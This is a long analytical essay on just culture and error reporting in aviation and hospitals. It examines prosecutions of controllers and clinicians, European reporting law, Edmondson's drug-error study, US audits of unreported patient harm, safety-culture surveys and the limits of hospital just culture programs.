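Houtman (2009) asked people in Dutch aviation about this fear for a master's thesis that Dekker supervised, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*. He conducted 57 interviews and collected 35 questionnaires. He spoke with pilots and controllers who had been through a judicial investigation and, as a rough control group, others who had not. He also interviewed police, judges, lawyers, insurers and journalists. He concluded that more forceful use of criminal law accompanied less willingness to report, though only "in some fields".

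Houtman also found that pilots and controllers often talked freely to the police after an incident, without legal advice, and incriminated themselves. This suggests that some people do not calculate their legal risk before they speak. One young pilot told him she would answer the police honestly after a hypothetical collision. She was appalled when he explained that they could arrest her for involuntary manslaughter based on her answers. People like her may become guarded only after they or their colleagues learn what an honest statement can lead to.

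The study measures what people say about reporting, not how much they report, and relies on Brüggen's earlier account for the drop in reporting. Houtman found many of his interviewees through personal contacts, and some people with relevant cases refused to take part. The questionnaires went to student pilots with little or no flying experience, some of whom he had taught. He had worked for the aviation police for about 20 years and then for LVNL, so he knew both sides well but was not a detached observer. Still, he did not argue for blanket protection, and wrote in one of his 30 proposals that immunity from prosecution is not a solution.

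### European law and its exceptions

EUROCONTROL's *Report on ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005) identified two legal obstacles to reporting, fear of prosecution and fear of losing confidentiality. The Dutch case is an example of the first and the Danish disclosure of the second. By then, EU Directive 2003/42 required every member state to have a mandatory and confidential reporting system. States were not to prosecute unintentional violations they learned of only because someone had reported them, except in cases of gross negligence, but the directive left national criminal law intact. This rule would not have protected the Schiphol controllers, because the prosecutor had heard about the incident from the Delta captain.

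The Dutch went further when they put the directive into practice. In LVNL (2024), a description of the arrangements for other providers, the main additions are these:

- Prosecutors have instructions to act only on accidents, serious incidents, serious danger or persistent violations, and only where the cause was intent or gross negligence.
- They need a judge's permission to obtain data from a company's internal safety investigation.
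- They cannot use a report as evidence against the person who made it, but they can use it against other people.

The last rule gives controllers a reason to hesitate before reporting an incident that involved a colleague. A court can also order a prosecution after a complaint, even if the prosecutor has decided against it.

Regulation 376/2014, which replaced the directive and has applied since November 2015, borrowed parts of the Dutch arrangement. *Just Culture Toolbox*, a guide from European controllers' unions, treats Article 16 of the Regulation as the binding legal basis for just culture. The Regulation protects people whose conduct fits their training and experience, but it excludes willful violations and gross negligence, so it is narrower than the Danish immunity of 2001 as Nørbjerg described it. It also applies inside companies, which must adopt internal rules explaining how they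 guarantee a just culture.

Someone still has to decide what counts as gross negligence, which is Dekker's objection to just culture in general. Dutch prosecutors discuss borderline cases four times a year with the aviation industry and the office that receives incident reports. LVNL tells prosecutors about serious incidents directly and later sends them its conclusions. Since 2014 it has also published a register of its serious incidents, which prosecutors use to check that LVNL follows up on them, according to its *Safety Communication* page. LVNL makes incidents public while the people involved remain protected, which is very different from the forced disclosure in Denmark.

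LVNL says that, as of 2024, no prosecution in commercial aviation had begun for more than ten years. It analyzes about 2,000 incident reports a year, which cover far more than the air traffic control errors in the earlier counts. The Public Prosecution Service has still acted outside commercial aviation. In one case it describes, a private pilot flew close to a gliding field and nearly hit a glider. The glider's occupants went to the police, and the pilot paid €1,000 to settle the case. Prosecutors count open reporting in a suspect's favor and may treat a failure to report as a reason to prosecute.

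Elsewhere the Regulation has had a mixed reception. Pont, a Belgian airline pilot, found in a master's thesis that organizations had a limited understanding of its just culture rules and that some did not comply with them. For a 2025 student study at Lund University, Bjørn and Grønlykke interviewed 13 captains at European airlines. The captains generally liked the idea of a just culture, but Bjørn and Grønlykke concluded that it had not yet done as much for reporting as it could. Neither study can show whether the Regulation led to more reports.

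Prosecutions in Switzerland show how much national criminal law still matters. In March 2011 a controller cleared two aircraft to take off on intersecting runways. One departed normally and the other stopped in time. The controller promptly reported the incident and faced no disciplinary action. Prosecutors still brought a case in 2014, but it ended without a conviction. In another case, Switzerland's Federal Court ruled against a controller over an incident that had caused no injury or damage. The controllers' employer, Skyguide, and controllers' associations in several countries condemned the prosecutions.

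The 2011 case shows that a controller can report promptly, satisfy the employer and still end up in court, but it began before the Regulation applied and so does not test the present rules. The Swiss cases do not settle how much prosecutions reduce reporting. In 2024 LVNL still described its own experience as one of the only documented cases of such an effect at an air traffic control provider. LVNL says that Belgium has changed its law along the lines of LVNL's arrangements, and that a parliamentary initiative in Switzerland drew on the Dutch documents.

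## Hospital error reports and what they measure

Unlike the Schiphol controllers, who feared a prosecutor, a nurse who gives the wrong drug is more likely to worry about her ward manager, and managers differ a great deal even within one hospital. In the early 1990s the physicians Lucien Leape and David Bates invited Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, to join a study of drug errors. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors.

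Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that injured a patient or could have done so. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Separately, Edmondson sent a survey about managers and colleagues to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

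Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates, the opposite of what she had expected. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the units came in the same order on both measures. Ratings of working relationships and unit performance gave almost the same result.

Taken literally, this meant that good managers were bad for patients. Better-led units might have had sicker patients, but adjusting for severity of illness made the relationship slightly stronger. Edmondson's explanation was that people in these units were more willing to report errors. She could check this because the investigators knew how they had learned of each error. These are the correlations with two ratings of the nurse manager:

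| How investigators learned of the error | Coaching | Setting direction |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports only | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Chart review as well | 0.31 | 0.41 |

A chart review depends much less on anyone's willingness to disclose errors. If better-led units really made more errors, the charts should have shown it about as clearly as the reports did. Drug injuries that involved no error were also unrelated to the unit features Edmondson tested.

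Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey answers nor the error counts, observed each unit, interviewed staff and ranked the eight by how openly they discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. The nurse manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish people for errors. A nurse on the most authoritarian unit recalled that her manager had made her feel "on trial" after she harmed a patient. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that managers of punitive units tended to wear business suits, while managers of open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

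With only eight units, however, a rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from just above zero to about 0.95, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the relationship than for its strength. The gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could also be due to chance. Agreement that mistakes are not held against people, a more direct measure of fear, correlated only 0.44 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also came up with her explanation after seeing the numbers, so the observer's ranking is important because he had not seen the results and could not have adjusted his ranking to fit them.

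Edmondson claimed only that people's willingness to report errors varies with how open they think their unit's leaders are. She wrote that actual errors are "confounded inextricably with detected errors" and that her data could not show whether open units make fewer errors. Harvard Magazine went further and said that encouraging people to bring up errors can significantly reduce mistakes in the long run, which may be true, but her study did not measure it.

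A larger study separated the effects of candor and care somewhat better. According to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*, Hannes Leroy and colleagues surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals and looked at the errors the teams reported six months later. Teams that felt safe speaking up reported more errors, while teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer. These results are consistent with candor increasing reports and care reducing them, but the researchers had no independent count of errors.

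A hospital executive who compares wards by their error reports may penalize the wards whose staff report errors most honestly. Edmondson also stresses that openness is a property of small work groups. A hospital can therefore have a blame culture on one ward and not on the next, whatever its official policy.

### Checking reports against patient records

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has twice measured underreporting nationally by starting from patients' records instead of staff reports. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008 and covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. Reviewers searched the patients' records, and physicians identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a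 patient. The office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded each event.

Staff had reported 40 (14%) of the 293 events that hospitals answered questions about. They were no more likely to report serious harm, and had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported deaths included four from excessive bleeding after patients received blood thinners.

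The reasons had little to do with punishment. Hospital administrators thought that in 62% of all events, staff had not seen anything they needed to report. Sometimes no error was visible, the harm was a known side effect, or the harm was so common that people had stopped noticing it. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, because hospitals train them to, but only 1 of the 17 catheter-related events. Another 25% were events that staff usually report. Administrators suspected that staff had lacked the time to report these, or that each person had assumed somebody else would.

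A nurse who sees an infection as an ordinary complication doesn't consider whether to report it, so offering her immunity or confidentiality won't make her do so. If the administrators were right, removing every other obstacle would have raised reporting from 14% to at most 38%, and any further increase would have required staff to recognize more events as reportable. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews had a list of the events that staff must report.

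The administrators' account is open to doubt, though, because they were explaining what other people had been thinking two years earlier, and a manager who frightens staff is unlikely to give that as the reason. Classifying a mistake as a complication is also convenient for the person who made it. The audit therefore shows that most of the gap can be explained without fear, but it does not rule out that fear played a part.

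The 14% is also a reporting rate for harm from medical care, not for errors. Nobody could have prevented some of that harm, and the auditors did not count near misses. They may have missed some reports too, because hospitals had poor records or worried about liability if they released the reports.

Staff had some reason to doubt that reporting would change anything. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events, and only 5 of the 40 led to a change in policy or practice.

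The Office of Inspector General repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives further details. The two audits compare as follows:

| | 2012 audit | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a hospital response | 293 | 266 |
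| What counted as captured | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting or other surveillance |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | none listed | 16% |

The second audit counted more ways of finding an event than the first. Medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. A hospital can therefore capture more harm even if its staff are no more willing to report it, so the two audits don't show whether incident reporting itself improved.

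Hospitals still missed events for mostly the same reasons. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. Follow-up also remained limited. Hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which the auditors had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to an improvement.

Even when a hospital captures a harm event, it may not report it to regulators. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, but hospitals had reported only 5 of those 15. The auditors attributed part of this to confusion about the rules. In one case, staff thought a patient had arrived with an infection that developed more than three days after admission.

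### Feedback and fear in staff surveys

Researchers have turned to surveys because record audits rarely involve asking staff why they kept quiet. Hospital staff answer a standard US questionnaire on about a dozen aspects of safety, including whether they hear what happened after an error and whether people hold mistakes against them. *Composite-level Comparative Results*, a table archived in 2008, summarizes the answers from about 380 hospitals. "Non-punitive response to error" scored lowest, with an average of 43% positive answers, and "feedback and communication about error" scored 62%.

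Burlison and colleagues, in the *Journal of Patient Safety*, used answers to the same questionnaire from 223,412 staff in 967 hospitals to examine which aspects of safety culture were associated with more frequent reporting. Feedback about error explained more of the differences in reporting than non-punitive response did, though both mattered. This agrees with the two-year study of operators, who said that being able to make a difference had mattered more to them than going unpunished.

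The survey measures reporting by asking respondents how often people in their unit report certain mistakes, on a scale from never to always, rather than by counting reports. Each respondent therefore rates both the supposed cause, feedback, and the supposed effect, reporting. Respondents may rate both higher if they like their workplace and lower if they are fed up with it. The two ratings would then be correlated even if feedback had no effect on reporting. The survey's large sample makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but doesn't remove this problem.

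More reporting could also lead to more feedback, because a unit can only give feedback on errors it knows about. Fear doesn't depend on reporting in the same way, so feedback could look more important than fear in the survey even if both affected reporting equally. To find out which matters more, researchers would need to introduce feedback in some units and protection from punishment in others, then compare the reports with an independent count of errors.

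Surveys from Saudi Arabia give mixed support. In *Patient safety culture in a large teaching hospital in Riyadh*, staff who rated feedback and non-punitive response highly said they had filed more reports, while those who rated teamwork and management support highly said they had filed fewer. The second result seems to be the reverse of Edmondson's, but these staff may just have worked in places where less went wrong. *Improving patient safety culture in Saudi Arabia (2012–2015)* also links feedback to more frequent reporting, again based on respondents' own answers.

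Croatia is a harder case for the view that feedback solves underreporting. *Culture of Blame* describes two hospitals where staff gave good scores to feedback about errors. In the one with the better overall safety culture, only 14 respondents had reported an adverse event. Croatian hospitals had a legal duty to report, yet the official national report for 2014 listed just 17 events of the most serious kinds. *Culture of Blame* presumes that fear explains the low reporting, but the American audits suggest that failure to recognize reportable harm could also explain much of it.

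### Two prosecutions

Some doctors and nurses have had to fear criminal prosecution as well as their managers. In February 2011 Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee doctor in charge of his care, had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues. A computer failure had also delayed test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a suspended prison sentence.

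A tribunal then suspended her for a year, but the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, wanted her struck off and won in the High Court in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August. Between the two rulings, many doctors came to believe that prosecutors had used the reflections on her mistakes she had written as part of her training. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defense, said her training portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury.

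The correction may have done little to reassure doctors, because their candor depends on what they expect to happen. A government-commissioned review led by Norman Williams heard about doctors' fears in 2018 and recommended that regulators lose the power to demand their reflections. But a doctor who says she intends to write more guardedly might still report errors to her hospital, or she might already have been writing guardedly before the case.

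The number of incidents actually reported to England's national database kept rising after both the conviction and the High Court ruling. But this is weak evidence that the case did no harm. The database received about two million reports a year from all kinds of staff, and doctors probably wrote only a small share. In the American audit of 2012, nurses wrote 31 of the 40 reports. Doctors could have become much more reluctant to report without visibly changing the total.

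In the American case, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was supposed to give the sedative Versed to a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, before a scan in December 2017. When Vaught couldn't find it in the electronic medicine cabinet, she overrode the cabinet's safeguards and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. She missed several warnings that it was the wrong drug, and Murphey died. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

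Nurses' organizations warned that the prosecution would discourage people from admitting errors. Their warning is plausible, especially because Vaught had admitted her error as soon as a colleague pointed it out. But it was a prediction, and nurses who say they will now keep quiet are only stating an intention. A proper test would compare error reports from the same hospitals before and after the case, and review patient charts to see whether the number of errors had changed.

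The case also shows that an individual's honesty may not be enough. Vaught told her colleagues what she had done, but Vanderbilt did not report the fatal error to state regulators as the law required. Federal inspectors learned of it only after an anonymous tip in 2018. Vaught lost her job and her license. Vanderbilt kept its Medicare funding by submitting a plan to correct the problems the inspectors had found.

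## Just culture programs in hospitals and what they changed

*Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) said that hospital leaders had to restore faith in just culture after RaDonda Vaught's conviction. Even before the verdict, nurses had feared being individually blamed for system failures, although many hospitals had by then spent more than a decade on just culture programs meant to remove that fear. A typical program includes a disciplinary policy, a set of questions for managers to work through after an error, and training in how to use them. Such a program can change how a hospital treats someone who makes a mistake, but it can't bind a prosecutor.

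### How a manager decides a case

In 1997 Reason published a series of questions for judging an unsafe act. A manager takes them in order:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, the act was sabotage or something close to it.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorized drug? If so, the manager asks whether a medical condition mitigates this.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If so, the manager asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Someone who broke a good procedure may have been reckless. If the procedure was bad, the fault lies mainly with the system.
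4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same in the same circumstances? If not, and if poor training, poor selection or inexperience doesn't explain the act, it may have been negligent.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? Anyone who gets this far is blameless, but a history suggests a need for training or counseling.

The fourth question, called the substitution test, is whether a colleague with the same training would probably have made the same mistake. If so, punishing one person leaves in place the conditions that led to the mistake, and others could repeat it.

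Marx's version, which American hospitals know better, sorts conduct into three classes. Barger, Marella and Charney (2011), in *Gap Assessment of Hospitals’ Adoption of the Just Culture Principles*, set out the definitions and the response to each:

| Class | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An inadvertent slip, lapse or mistake | Console |
| At-risk behavior | A choice that increases risk, by someone who doesn't recognize the risk or wrongly believes it is justified | Coach |
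| Reckless behavior | A choice to consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Discipline |

Someone who repeatedly makes errors or takes risks can also face discipline if neither the system nor a lack of coaching explains the behavior. The amount of harm caused does not affect this decision. Marx's followers call the temptation to punish according to harm "severity bias", and Parkland's points system was an extreme case of it.

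Suppose a nurse on a night shift has to give a patient a blood pressure drug. A different drug comes in a similar vial and is kept in the next drawer, and she picks it up by mistake. The hospital requires nurses to scan the barcode first, which would have caught the error, but the ward's scanner often fails, so she skips the scan. The patient becomes seriously ill and then recovers.

Two managers would probably agree that the employee who picked up the wrong vial of medication made a human error and that they should console her. She didn't mean to do it, and a colleague could easily have done the same.

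Two managers could disagree about a nurse's skipped scan, because she knowingly broke a procedure. One points out that the scanner fails several times a shift and that most nurses on the ward skip the scan. He concludes that the procedure was unworkable and the behavior at-risk, so he would coach her and replace the scanner. The other points out that a working scanner was two minutes away on the next ward, and that the nurse had attended a briefing about a similar mix-up a month earlier. She concludes that the nurse knew the risk and disregarded it, which is reckless and calls for discipline.

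The managers accept the same facts but disagree about how much inconvenience makes a rule unworkable and what the nurse was thinking when she skipped the scan. The substitution test doesn't help much, because she passes if they compare her with nurses on her own ward but may fail if they compare her with nurses across the hospital. The test also shows only whether conduct is normal, so a dangerous shortcut passes if everyone on the ward takes it.

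The outcome may depend on the nurse's own account. If she says she forgot to scan the vial, her manager should console her, but if she admits she chose not to, she can expect coaching at best. Admitting the choice is more useful to the hospital because it reveals the faulty scanner, but it is riskier for her. Marx's hospital worker with the unlabeled blood tubes faced the same dilemma under an ordinary disciplinary policy, and a just culture program only partly removes it.

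### Dekker's objection and the restorative alternative

Cases like this are why Dekker asks who gets to draw the line, since whoever draws it has power over the person they are judging. Barger and colleagues have some evidence that senior staff benefit from this power. They surveyed leaders at ten Pennsylvania hospitals, who on average tended to agree that physicians were less likely than other staff to be disciplined in similar circumstances.

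Defenders of the tests can argue that managers will judge their staff with or without a flow chart, and that a written test at least makes them give reasons, which the employee can dispute. This is a fair argument against simply abolishing the tests. But it doesn't address Dekker's point about who decides, since the manager who applies the test may also have written the rota or put off replacing the scanner.

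In Dekker's restorative alternative, the people involved ask who has been hurt, what those people need, and whose job it is to meet those needs, instead of which rule someone broke and what that person deserves. The injured patient and the family come first, but the nurse who made the mistake may also have been hurt. She remains accountable in that she has to explain what happened and help put it right. *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* names Dekker, Leape and the physician Albert Wu as researchers who argue that punishment makes it harder for an organization to learn from mistakes.

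The restorative approach is weakest with someone who won't take part, or who apologizes and then does the same thing again. A hospital would eventually have to decide whether to dismiss that person, and somebody would again have to judge which behavior is unacceptable.

The best-known trial of restorative practice took place at Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust that provides mental health and community care around Liverpool. The trust began to replace its disciplinary approach in 2016. In a 2019 study, Kaur, de Boer and colleagues interviewed staff and used the trust's records of costs, suspensions and absence to build an economic model. Suspensions and dismissals had fallen, and staff reported more adverse events. The researchers estimated a benefit of about £2.5 million, or 1% of the trust's total costs.

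The Mersey Care study had no control group, so it compared the trust only with its own past. The £2.5 million benefit depends on the assumption that the restorative approach caused half of the savings found. The fall in suspensions shows that managers carried out the policy, since they decide whom to suspend, but not that care became safer. Reports to England's national database were also rising in those years, so Mersey Care's might have risen anyway. The study's authors included the trust's chief executive and its head of human resources, as well as Dekker. The study is good evidence that a large health organization can punish far fewer people without obvious financial harm. It is much weaker evidence about reporting, and it did not test whether patients came to less harm.

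### Whether staff feel less punished

Most American hospitals with a just culture program use some version of the tests rather than the restorative approach. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, examined how well these programs had worked. He approached 457 hospitals with a survey about peer review, in which doctors examine their colleagues' cases, and also asked about just culture. Of the 270 hospitals that answered, 211 (78%) had adopted it. HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals* gives 70%, and Physician's Weekly (2018) gives 79%. Non-response matters more than these discrepancies, because the 211 hospitals were only 46% of those he approached, and hospitals with a program may have been more willing to answer.

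More than half of the respondents thought just culture had helped, and 27% saw no effect. Edwards compared these impressions with public quality ratings and the staff survey run by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The survey's score for "non-punitive response to error" had barely changed. Edwards concluded that the culture of blame had persisted and wrote that "self-reporting would be career suicide" in such an environment.

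The score is the average share of positive answers. These are the results from several rounds:

| Year of report | Questionnaire | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Original | 43% |
| 2008 | Original | 44% |
| 2016 | Original | 45% |
| 2018 | Original | 47% |
| 2024 | Revised | 64% |

The 2018 figure comes from *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures?”* (Lean Blog, 2018), in which the management consultant Mark Graban plotted the answers over time and saw little change. The 2024 figure comes from *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by AONL, the US association of nurse leaders.

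On the original questionnaire, the score rose by 4 points in 11 years. It then appears to have risen by 17 points in six years, but AHRQ changed the questions during that period. The original score combined three statements: staff feel their mistakes are held against them, a report feels like writing up the person rather than the problem, and staff worry that mistakes go into their personnel file. The revised version drops the last statement and adds two, on whether a unit focuses on learning rather than blame and whether it supports staff involved in errors.

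Dropping the statement about personnel files would have raised the score even if nothing else had changed. AHRQ's *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture 2008 Comparative Database Report* (2008) shows that only 36% of answers to this statement were positive. The average for all three statements was 44%, so the other two must have averaged about 48%.

AHRQ's contractor also tested the whole questionnaire. *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, by Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues, reports that staff at the same hospitals were randomly given either the old or the new version. In 2017 the new version scored 17 points higher on average, so the team revised it. In a second trial at 25 hospitals, most items still scored higher on the new version, by an average of 7 points. Slides from AHRQ list response to error among the measures with the largest differences. Much of the apparent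 improvement by 2024 could therefore come from the wording, although some of it may be real.

The hospitals also differ from year to year. They take part voluntarily, and AHRQ warns on its *SOPS Hospital Database* page that they do not represent all US hospitals. Hospitals were due to submit another round of results in June 2026, according to AHRQ's *The SOPS® Databases Submission System*. Those results should allow a fairer comparison with 2024 than the old scores do.

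Even the flat score before 2018 is hard to interpret as evidence about just culture, because it covers hospitals with and without programs, and many programs may be older than the survey reports. Barger and colleagues describe a 2007 survey by Pennsylvania's patient safety agency in which 70% of the 118 responding hospitals claimed to have at least partly implemented a just culture. If other states were similar, a flat score after 2007 can't show what happened when those hospitals adopted it. But in that case the starting score of 43% is itself disappointing, because it comes from staff at hospitals that mostly claimed to have a just culture already.

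Managers also see their hospitals as less punitive than their staff do. In the 2008 report, 62% of answers from administrators and managers on non-punitive response to error were positive, compared with 35% from patient care assistants. The gap between staff positions was wider on this measure than on any other in the survey. An executive who tells a researcher that the hospital has a just culture may sincerely believe it, even if the people most exposed to discipline do not.

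The Just Culture Company, a training business that Marx founded, and ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, are more optimistic. They say that 60% of health workers now see their organization's response to error as non-punitive, according to the trade magazine 24x7. They also claim that organizations committed to just culture can improve punitive responses by up to 35% in one year.

These claims come from a party that sells the training. "As high as" describes the best result and leaves out the average. Neither account includes the number of organizations that took part, whether there was a comparison group, or whether 35% means percentage points or a relative change. The same analysis ranks aviation among the most punitive of 12 industries and health care among the least. This is surprising because hospitals borrowed the idea of a just culture largely from aviation, and no one could rely on the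 ranking without a clear account of who answered the questions.

### Reports, repairs and harm to patients

Staff could feel safer without reporting any more errors, and more reports don't necessarily lead a hospital to fix anything. There is most evidence about staff attitudes, less about reporting, less still about repairs, and least about harm.

Edwards found no improvement in how often staff said events were reported. He also asked hospitals how they found cases for peer review. Only 25 of the 270 hospitals listed self-reporting among their three main sources, and those 25 were no more likely than the others to have adopted just culture. But peer review covers only part of what goes wrong in a hospital, and a nurse who reports a drug error usually does so through another channel. The peer review finding is therefore better evidence of doctors' willingness to bring their own cases to colleagues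 than of reporting in general.

Hardly anyone has measured whether just culture programs lead hospitals to fix the problems staff report. Barger and colleagues asked hospital leaders whether work changes after someone reports a safety concern, and the answers averaged 1.2 on a scale from −2 to 2. These were some of the leaders' most favorable answers, but they are opinions from the people responsible for making the changes. The 2012 federal audit used a more objective measure and found that 5 of 40 reports led to a change in policy or practice. But the auditors did not compare hospitals with and without just culture programs, so their count can't show whether the programs help.

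Edwards found no more of a link between just culture and hospitals' publicly available patient safety results than chance would produce. This seems to conflict with broader research on safety culture. Sorra and colleagues cite studies in which hospitals with better culture scores had fewer infections after colon surgery, fewer hospital-acquired conditions and fewer adverse events. ECRI lists other studies that link a positive safety culture to fewer readmissions and lower mortality.

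The conflict is smaller than it looks because a safety culture score also covers staffing, teamwork, handovers between shifts and support from management, any of which could affect infections without a just culture program. A hospital with enough nurses, for example, might have happier staff and healthier patients. So these studies give a reason to care about safety culture, but they don't show that training managers to use a disciplinary test will reduce infections.

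In 2015 Howell and colleagues compared reporting rates at English hospitals with mortality and found no significant association. The finding doesn't rule out that reporting makes hospitals safer, because reporting rates at whole hospitals are as ambiguous as those on Edmondson's units. A high rate can reflect candor or frequent errors. If candor went with fewer deaths and frequent errors with more deaths, the two could cancel out.

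### Programs that hospitals adopted but did not carry out

The disappointing results could mean that just culture doesn't work or that most hospitals never really tried it. Lean Blog makes the second argument, asking what "adopted" means when a hospital still has a culture of blame. This argument can excuse any failure, because anyone can say afterwards that a program without results wasn't a genuine just culture. It therefore needs evidence of what hospitals did, independent of the results.

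Pennsylvania's patient safety agency suspected that hospitals had overstated their progress toward a just culture in 2007, and several admitted this when it looked for volunteers. In early 2011, safety officers at ten hospitals reviewed their own policies, investigations and disciplinary records against 13 questions. Together the hospitals scored 62 of a possible 220 points. One hospital scored 20 of a possible 22, and the other nine together scored 42 of 198, or 21%.

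Only one hospital's policies defined human error, at-risk behavior and recklessness, which its managers would need to distinguish to apply Marx's approach. Only three hospitals consistently based discipline on the quality of a person's choice rather than the harm it caused. Eight of the safety officers found that their hospitals did not discipline people for human errors unless they had been reckless, yet the leaders surveyed at the same hospitals tended to agree that managers disciplined staff for mistakes. Either the records missed informal punishment or the leaders defined discipline more broadly.

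Ten volunteers are a small sample, and some joined because they already knew that their culture fell short. Marx's company at the time, Outcome Engineering, designed the test and helped to score it. The company sold just culture services, so it stood to benefit if hospitals learned that they needed more of them. But the central finding is hard to attribute to these problems, because checking whether a policy defines the three classes leaves little room for judgment.

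Edwards's follow-up conversations suggest similar problems elsewhere. Some hospitals treated just culture as a stand-alone program, while others saw it as a set of principles for nurses. At one hospital, union leaders expected it to lead to more punishment. At another, according to HealthExec, senior leaders resisted it because they did not think the patient's outcome should determine the response, even though just culture teaches the same thing. Researchers also use the term in different ways. *Role of the regulator in enabling a just culture* distinguishes culpability tests, restorative justice and a general freedom to speak up, so two hospitals that say they have adopted just culture may have adopted different things.

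Edwards did not measure these differences, and they could have hidden a real benefit. Suppose a program cuts patient harm by 10% when managers follow it, but only a quarter of the 211 hospitals do. Those 211 hospitals would average 2.5% less harm than the 59 hospitals without a program, a difference far too small to detect in a comparison of this size. Edwards's advice to be cautious about just culture "in the absence of proof of efficacy" is still reasonable, because hospitals pay for the program as their managers actually carry it out.

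The University of North Carolina's medical center in Chapel Hill is an exception because it changed its rules. Its patient safety officer, Celeste Mayer, described the work in an AHRQ webcast, *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* (2016). The hospital joined nine others in a year-long project with Marx's company in 2006, but did not approve a new disciplinary policy until 2008. Mayer thought the hardest part was accepting that the outcome would not determine how the hospital treated the person.

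The policy refers 14 times to Marx's flow chart, which the hospital calls an algorithm. Managers must record how they used it whenever they counsel or discipline someone, and the employee sees and signs the record. If a case approaches dismissal, the employee relations department checks that the manager followed the policy. All new managers receive an hour of training, but frontline staff receive none, because the hospital expects them to learn about just culture from how their managers treat them.

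In 2008 the hospital's score for non-punitive response was 39%, below the national average. The score rose most between the 2008 and 2009 surveys and continued to rise afterward. This timing fits the new policy, which is better evidence than an executive's claim to have adopted just culture. But there was no comparison hospital, and all the other parts of the survey also improved, so something broader may have been changing.

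The number of error reports did not change. When an audience member asked about this, Mayer said that other things affect whether staff use the reporting system, and that the information they enter "does not freely flow back out for learning". The webcast's moderator replied that the parts of the survey are all correlated, so a better score for non-punitive response could only help reporting, but at this hospital the score had improved without any change in the number of reports.

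Poor implementation can therefore explain the flat national score, but not why a hospital that changed its rules and improved its score didn't receive more reports. Mayer's explanation fits what the operators in the two-year study said about being able to make a difference. In the inequality for the decision to report, the new policy probably lowered q, the chance of a sanction, while p, the chance that a report leads to a repair, stayed about the same.

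## Staff warnings at Mid Staffordshire

At the North Carolina hospital, staff came to feel less punished but reported no more than before. By contrast, staff at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands filed 1,772 reports from 2005 to 2009, about one a day, of serious incidents in which they gave staffing levels as a factor. The hospital stayed short of nurses throughout. Patients went without pain relief, the right medication or help to reach the toilet. At times receptionists decided how urgently emergency patients needed treatment.

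The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated English hospitals, investigated the hospital from March to October 2008 and interviewed over 300 people. Robert Francis, a barrister, later chaired two inquiries. His first report, in 2010, covered the hospital itself and found that the board was "disconnected from what was actually happening in the hospital", as quoted in a summary by Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks. In his second, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), he examined why the many bodies overseeing the hospital had not stepped in. He said the problems were exposed mainly by a group of patients and relatives who kept complaining.

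### The pressures on managers and staff

Hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. At Stafford, if a shift had too many "breaches" of this target, a senior nurse from that shift had to explain them at a meeting the next morning. Chris Turner, a trainee emergency doctor who arrived in October 2007, told the inquiry that almost every day managers threatened nurses with losing their jobs, and that nurses often left these meetings in tears.

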